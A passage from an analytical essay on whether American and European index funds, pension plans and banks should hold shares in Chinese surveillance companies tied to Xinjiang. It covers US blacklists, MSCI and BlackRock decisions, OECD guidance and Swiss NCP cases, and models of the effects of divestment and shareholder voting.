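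American funds may have held SenseTime even though it is not among the 67 securities that the committee identified. The committee left out the parent companies of blacklisted businesses, with one exception, a solar materials company listed in New York. The SenseTime company that trades in Hong Kong is the parent of a blacklisted business.

The ten securities that MSCI deleted in January 2021 made up 0.28 per cent of its emerging markets investable index. In 2023, by the committee's estimate, 0.80 per cent of the same index was still in companies on one of the government's lists or in their subsidiaries. The two figures do not cover the same group, because the government had added companies to its lists in between. Even so, the share in companies that Washington had flagged for other purposes was much larger than the share MSCI had removed because of the ban.

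### The position in December 2026

The order is still in force. In November 2026, Trump extended the national emergency underlying it for another year, according to *美国将禁止投资据称与中国军队有关联的公司的禁令延长一年* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. American funds may still own Dahua and iFlytek.

The size of the funds' holdings has certainly changed since 2023, because share prices have moved and MSCI reviews its indexes every quarter. In February 2024, MSCI announced that it would remove six of the securities the committee had identified. Neither iFlytek nor Dahua was among them, and the committee thought the removals probably reflected market value and similar measures. Either company could be removed from an index for the same reasons, so its removal alone would not show that MSCI had acted on concerns about Xinjiang.

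The committee wanted Congress to ban investment in companies on any of the main government lists, but Congress has so far done less. The COINS Act, passed as part of the defence authorisation law for 2026, deals mainly with private investment in Chinese technology. For listed shares, it requires reports on whether companies already on government blacklists also qualify for the NS-CMIC List. In a letter about carrying out the act, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) urged the administration to prohibit investment in the traded securities of blacklisted companies.

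Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the reports as biennial reviews of the companies on the 1260H List. Such a review would cover Dahua. It might not cover iFlytek, which is not on that list, unless the government also examines the Entity List.

Even if a company were found to qualify for the investment ban, the ban would not apply until the Treasury named the company. The Treasury may be reluctant to name every company on the 1260H List, which as of June 2026 includes Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the battery maker CATL. Forcing American funds to sell all of them would disrupt the market far more than removing Hikvision did. Dahua and iFlytek are much smaller, and the Treasury could name them without naming the others.

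Some states have gone further than Washington with their own pension money. Florida State Board of Administration's *Prohibited Investments in China List* (2025) had 614 entries in December 2025, 22 of them new that quarter. Some companies appear more than once because they have several share classes. Florida's retirement system once held Hikvision shares, but the names on the list suggest more concern with Chinese state ownership than with surveillance. They include a Beijing brewery, a steelmaker and the Hong Kong arm of the Bank of China. Florida also bars Bluestar Adisseo, a maker of animal feed additives whose shares the House committee had found in American funds. The company belongs to a Chinese state-owned chemical group on the 1260H List, but federal law still allows funds to hold subsidiaries of this kind.

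MSCI's practice does not appear to have changed. Caixin's *MSCI Adds Zhipu, Semiconductor Firms to China Index, Drops Solar Names* (2026) reported that MSCI announced in August 2026 that it would add Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models, to its China Index after trading closed on 31 August. Zhipu was one of 33 additions, 31 of them A-shares. According to China Economic Review's *MSCI adds AI, semiconductor stocks to China Index, removes solar names* (2026), most of these were in semiconductor equipment, materials and electronics manufacturing.

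The US government had put Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology and nine related companies on the Entity List in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It accused them of helping to modernise China's military through AI research, so the case is not about Xinjiang. But MSCI did not consider the export blacklist an obstacle, just as it hadn't in 2019.

One addition would be weak evidence of a rule, but the House committee had found the same pattern in reverse among companies that the Treasury had removed from the NS-CMIC List. MSCI added them to its indexes within one to three months of their becoming eligible.

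## What investors are responsible for, and whether selling changes anything

US law allowed funds to own iFlytek and Dahua, so the firms that build indexes and the managers that sell funds could decide whether to include them. The index provider MSCI and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, both told the House Select Committee on the CCP that they had little freedom to leave out particular companies, and each attributed the decision largely to the other.

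### Who decides what an index fund owns

MSCI says its indexes "mirror" a market. On this view an index is a measurement, and dropping companies MSCI disapproved of would make it less accurate. MSCI states in its legal notices that including a share is not a recommendation to buy it. A fund manager who wants to avoid certain companies can license a custom index without them.

BlackRock told the committee that it had limited discretion to exclude a company from a fund while that company remained in the index the fund followed. This argument has some merit, because if BlackRock sold iFlytek and the shares then doubled, investors could fairly complain that they hadn't got the index fund they paid for.

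The committee accepted neither argument. It pointed out that MSCI makes judgements at every step, first about how open a country is to foreign investors and then about whether they can readily trade a given share. MSCI gave China a "+", meaning "no major issues", for the stability of its economic institutions and did not explain the score. BlackRock writes the prospectuses of its own funds, so it decides how closely they must follow an index.

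The inclusion factor for A-shares is a good test of the claim that MSCI only measures the market. When MSCI asked investors in 2019 about raising the factor from 5 to 20 per cent, BlackRock opposed the plan and argued for 10. MSCI announced "overwhelming support" and raised the factor to 20. It gave the committee no calculation that produced that number. MSCI negotiated the factor with investors, so it was doing more than measuring the market.

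If the factor had been 10 per cent, index funds would have held about half as much of every A-share. China's total weight in the Emerging Markets Index rose only from 30.92 to 31.93 per cent, because the larger A-share weight mostly displaced Chinese shares listed elsewhere. Because of that small rise, the committee thought the factor had made little difference. But it made more difference for Hikvision, Dahua and iFlytek, which were A-shares, because the weight of A-shares rose from 0.72 to 3.33 per cent.

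The episode also helps BlackRock's case a little, because it shows that MSCI could overrule even a customer of that size. The committee did not report BlackRock's reasons, so the 10 per cent figure is not evidence that BlackRock took an ethical stand.

In April 2024 the committee found that none of the managers and index providers it examined sold a product designed to exclude companies on the government's security and human rights lists. BlackRock sold funds that excluded China altogether, so an ordinary saver could hold all of MSCI's Chinese companies or none. BlackRock asked MSCI and other index providers to discuss the matter only after the committee opened its investigation.

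Large clients have more choice. According to the Swiss NCP's *Follow-Up Statement* (2026), the Swiss bank UBS said that in 2025 it worked with clients and index providers on custom indexes with sustainability criteria. MSCI is right that the option exists, but someone has to request it and pay for it. MSCI earns fees based on the assets in funds that follow its indexes, so it has little reason to promote a version that few people would buy.

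Funds with an ethical label could also hold Hikvision. UBS ran one that tracked MSCI's China ESG index, which favours companies with good environmental, social and governance records. MSCI assessed companies' conduct for this index and still included Hikvision. The Swiss NCP's *Initial Assessment* (2021) records that in 2019 the UBS fund held 4,400 Hikvision shares worth $20,682, or 0.25 per cent of its assets.

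The committee also found that BlackRock's All-China Opportunities Fund, which was actively managed and not constrained by an index, had 6.66 per cent of its money in companies on the government's lists or their affiliates in June 2023, compared with 4.20 per cent for its benchmark. The example is embarrassing for BlackRock, but it involves little of the money. Of the $1.899 billion that the committee traced to BlackRock, $1.366 billion was in exchange-traded index funds and $437 million in three index mutual funds, which leaves at most $96 million for active managers. BlackRock was right that the problem lay overwhelmingly in its index funds, but it had more power to change those funds than it admitted.

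### What a small shareholder owes

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. John Ruggie, the professor who wrote them, said in 2015 that they clearly apply to institutional investors (Brooksbank, 2015, *Human rights principles clearly apply to minority investors*). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has matching guidelines for multinational companies. These are voluntary for companies, but each government that adopts them must run a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that hears complaints.

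The OECD's *Responsible business conduct for institutional investors* (2017) distinguishes three ways a business, including an investor, can be involved in harm. It can cause the harm, contribute to it by substantially helping or encouraging someone else to cause it, or be "directly linked" to it through a business relationship without having contributed. Small shareholders will almost never count as contributors to harm by a company in their portfolio, but in the vast majority of cases they are directly linked to it.

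A pension fund with a small stake in Hikvision may be "directly linked" to harm in Xinjiang, but it would not owe compensation to anyone there. It should still look for such problems among its holdings, use whatever influence it has, and be ready to explain why if it keeps the shares. For index investors, the OECD suggests raising the issue with the index provider or, where the harm is severe, moving to a tailored index.

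The OECD generally treats selling as a last resort, except when the harm is most severe. It asks investors to consider how much influence they have, how serious the abuse is, and whether the holding is "crucial", meaning that it has no reasonable substitute. These factors clearly favor selling Hikvision, because the abuse was severe, small foreign shareholders had almost no influence, and a diversified fund can do without one camera maker. Even so, the OECD only advises such an investor to consider selling.

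Large investors have resisted even this. Norges Bank's investment arm, which runs the Norwegian fund, argued that the guidelines did not apply to minority shareholders, according to IPE. But Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, has since told the trade union confederation LO that from 2027 the fund's ethical rules will be based on the UN principles and the OECD guidelines (LO (2026)).

In June 2020 the Society for Threatened Peoples, a campaign group, complained about UBS's links with Hikvision to the Swiss National Contact Point, which handles complaints under the OECD guidelines for multinational companies. UBS replied that the shares belonged to its funds and clients, that the Chinese state had committed the alleged abuses, and that the US export blacklist did not restrict share trading. It also warned that a broad reading of the guidelines would give banks unmanageable responsibilities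 and could cut whole industries off from public finance.

In January 2021 the Swiss NCP decided that it could not rule out a direct link between the ESG fund and the alleged abuses. It found that UBS had no business relationship with Hikvision where the bank merely held shares in custody for clients. The UN human rights office disagreed that October. Linklaters' *Nominee shareholders responsible for human rights impacts of investees says UN* explains that, in the office's view, a bank providing custody services does have a business relationship with the company whose shares it holds.

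Mediation ended without agreement on the campaigners' main remaining demand, that UBS adopt "exit clauses" letting it drop a company over human rights. UBS promised to take a leading role in raising the issue across the industry, according to the Swiss NCP's *Final Statement* (2021). The campaigners thought UBS was passing its own responsibility to others.

In a case about American private prisons, the Swiss National Contact Point's (NCP) *Final Statement* (2025) recommended that UBS screen its index funds for human rights risks and press for clearer international guidance. UBS answered that screening was the index providers' job. In July 2026 the NCP found no sign that UBS had taken a leading role in the discussions about guidance. It also conceded that dropping single companies from index funds "may not be feasible" and suggested that UBS engage with them directly. For a company like Hikvision,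 engagement is probably less promising than dropping it from the fund.

### Fiduciary duty and the argument for leaving it to governments

Pension trustees must look after their members' money, and the OECD acknowledges that some see any departure from a standard index as imprudent. The usual measure of departure is tracking error, the volatility of the gap between a fund's return and its index's return. For a fund that drops one company and spreads the money over the rest of the index, the formula is simple:

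tracking error = company's weight × volatility of its return relative to the rest of the index

In 2023, iFlytek made up roughly 0.016 per cent of BlackRock's largest emerging markets fund, based on its share of the committee's total. If its return typically differed from that of the other shares by 40 percentage points a year, dropping it would produce a tracking error of 0.0064 per cent, or 64 cents on $10,000. Excluding iFlytek would therefore add almost no investment risk, though licensing and running a separate index would also cost money.

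The companies that the committee counted made up 0.89 per cent of the Emerging Markets Index. If they beat the index by 20 percentage points in a year, a fund without them would fall behind by about 0.18 points, or $18 on $10,000, which most savers could tolerate. Excluding every company on today's 1260H List, which includes Alibaba and Tencent, could raise or lower a fund's returns by far more. Trustees can reasonably object to excluding the whole list, but they still have no good financial reason to keep iFlytek.

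The better objection is that sanctions are a job for governments. A government can investigate, hear appeals and apply one rule to everyone, whereas thousands of trustees would each have to weigh evidence from another country and would sometimes get it wrong. An investor who sold a stake in Megvii in May 2019 because of its supposed role in the Xinjiang police app would have acted on a finding that Human Rights Watch corrected a month later.

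But governments choose their targets for many reasons. The US Treasury has never explained why its investment ban covers Hikvision and not Dahua, and a trustee who waits for the Treasury in effect adopts its priorities. The OECD's recommendations also go beyond what the law requires. An investor who finds the evidence weak can ask for more, as the Norwegian council did, without leaving the whole question to the US government.

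In *Passively Funding Crimes Against Humanity*, Patterson and Goodman identified six companies that were in MSCI's Emerging Markets Index in November 2022 and had helped build camps or other parts of the repressive apparatus in Xinjiang. They called on index providers to blacklist such companies and on the US government to align its various lists with the investment ban.

Princeton and LACERA said that limited partners in private funds have less control than index investors after they commit their money. Before then, they have more. The OECD recommends that they examine a manager's approach to human rights before signing and keep checking afterwards. Some agreements already rule out investments in firearms or gambling, so one could presumably rule out surveillance equipment for police forces. A general ban on "human rights abuses" would be harder to enforce because the two sides could argue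 over whether each deal violated it.

Timing is the main difficulty. IDG invested in SenseTime in 2014, before the campaign in Xinjiang began, and anyone drafting a clause then would have had to anticipate how police would use facial recognition. By the time Silver Lake invested in 2018, the risk was much easier to see. A single pension plan might still have lacked the bargaining power to insist on a clause, but 14 asking together would have been harder to refuse. One technology investor told Mac that being a limited partner was "not an excuse" for ignorance. That seems right for large institutions that had the chance to ask.

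### What happens when an investor sells

The Swiss NCP reasoned that by buying Hikvision shares, the UBS fund "contributes to the funding of Hikvision". Taken literally, this is usually wrong, because funds normally buy shares from other investors. In that case, Hikvision would have received none of the $20,682.

Refusing to take part in a venture round or a listing, by contrast, denies the company cash unless another investor provides it, as Chinese investors did in SenseTime's Hong Kong listing. It is harder to judge whether others would have replaced Western investors in the earlier rounds, although SenseTime and Megvii both had Chinese backers as well.

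Selling existing shares could still hurt a company indirectly. If enough investors refuse to own it, the rest must hold more of it than they would like, and they will do so only at a lower price. The company must then sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. This means its cost of capital, the return that investors demand, has risen, and some projects are no longer worth funding. A weak share price also makes stock options less attractive to staff and reduces what early backers can earn by selling after a listing.

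How large is the effect? Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen modelled it in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). In their model it depends mainly on how much of investors' wealth takes part in the boycott, how much of the market they boycott, and how closely the boycotted shares move with the others. They concluded that it was too small to meaningfully affect companies' decisions. A textbook version of the reasoning gives:

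rise in required return = P × V² × W × D/(1 − D) × (1 − C²)

P is the extra yearly return that investors demand for owning shares instead of a riskless asset. V is the company's volatility divided by the market's, and W is the company's share of the market. D is the fraction of wealth held by investors who refuse to own the company. C is the correlation between its returns and those of other shares. The term D/(1 − D) is the extra amount that the remaining investors must hold. The last term shrinks the effect when the company resembles others, because the remaining investors can offset the extra holding by selling similar shares.

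A hypothetical company makes up 0.1 per cent of the market, is twice as volatile as the market and has a correlation of 0.5 with it. If the market risk premium, P, is 6 per cent and investors with a fifth of all wealth refuse to own the company, its required return rises by 0.0045 percentage points. On $1 billion of new capital, that comes to $45,000 a year, which is too little to make a camera maker cancel a factory.

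The model assumes that other investors can freely buy the shares. China's market is partly closed, so it may be more realistic to treat A-shares as a separate market. Suppose foreigners hold 5 per cent of the wealth in that market and all of them boycott a company that makes up 1 per cent of it. With the other figures unchanged, the company's required return rises by about 0.01 percentage points. The company is a bigger part of this smaller market, but foreigners matter less in it. The effect becomes large only when nearly everyone refuses to hold the shares, which is unlikely while Chinese investors are willing to buy.

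Share prices are a rough check on this estimate. If investors require a 10 per cent return and expect dividends to grow by 5 per cent a year, a rise of 0.0045 percentage points in the required return should lower the price by about 0.09 per cent, far too little to notice on a normal trading day. Hikvision fell 1.4 per cent the day after MSCI announced its removal, much more than this calculation predicts, but ordinary news could explain the fall. Forced selling by index funds can also lower a price temporarily without raising the cost of capital for long.

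The October 2019 blacklisting is even harder to interpret, because it threatened Hikvision's supply of American components as well as its reputation with investors. The November 2020 ban on American investment in Hikvision is a better test, because Dahua was under the same export restrictions but not the ban. A lasting gap between the two companies' share prices after that date would be some evidence that losing American shareholders mattered, although Hikvision's alleged military links could also have frightened customers.

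### Keeping the shares and voting

If selling does so little, keeping the shares and voting may look better. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales made that case in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). An investor who sells bears the whole cost of giving up a good investment and barely affects the company. A vote costs almost nothing and matters only if it changes the result. In their model, voting leads to the best outcome for society when most investors care even slightly about the harm, but selling does so only if every investor cares a great deal. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting.

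Hikvision is a poor fit for the model's good case. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group held 41.6 per cent of it, according to the Council on Ethics, while Norway's fund, one of the largest investors in the world, held 0.32 per cent. Matching the state group's stake would have taken 130 shareholders of that size. If everyone voted, opponents would have needed about 86 per cent of all the other shares to win a majority. Foreign shareholders could not have outvoted the state group alone at any turnout, because foreign ownership is limited to 30 per cent, which is less than the state group's stake.

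Shareholders usually cannot vote on individual contracts. The OECD notes that even shareholders as a whole can direct a board to take a specific action only in exceptional circumstances. Investors are left with private persuasion, which Hikvision could easily ignore. It did not answer the Norwegian council's specific questions in 2019, and AkademikerPension never received the report it had been promised.

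Investor pressure has worked on other companies. The OECD gives investors much of the credit for getting Soco, a British-listed oil company, to stop exploring in Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Dutch NCP thought that dialogue and selling by some investors both appeared to have helped with Mylan, a drug company whose product American prisons could use in executions. Selling may have mattered there because it publicly embarrassed the company, an effect the cost-of-capital model leaves out. But neither company had the Chinese state as its main shareholder, or a government as the customer for what investors objected to.

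An investor may also sell because it does not want to profit from the surveillance of Uyghurs. That reason holds even if a fund in Shanghai immediately buys the shares, but the sale does not protect people in Xinjiang.

In December 2024, Hikvision announced the end of its contracts with five Xinjiang local governments. By then it had been out of the main global indexes for almost four years and under American export restrictions for five. Investors may have played some part, but the export restrictions, which directly threatened its supplies, are at least as likely an explanation.
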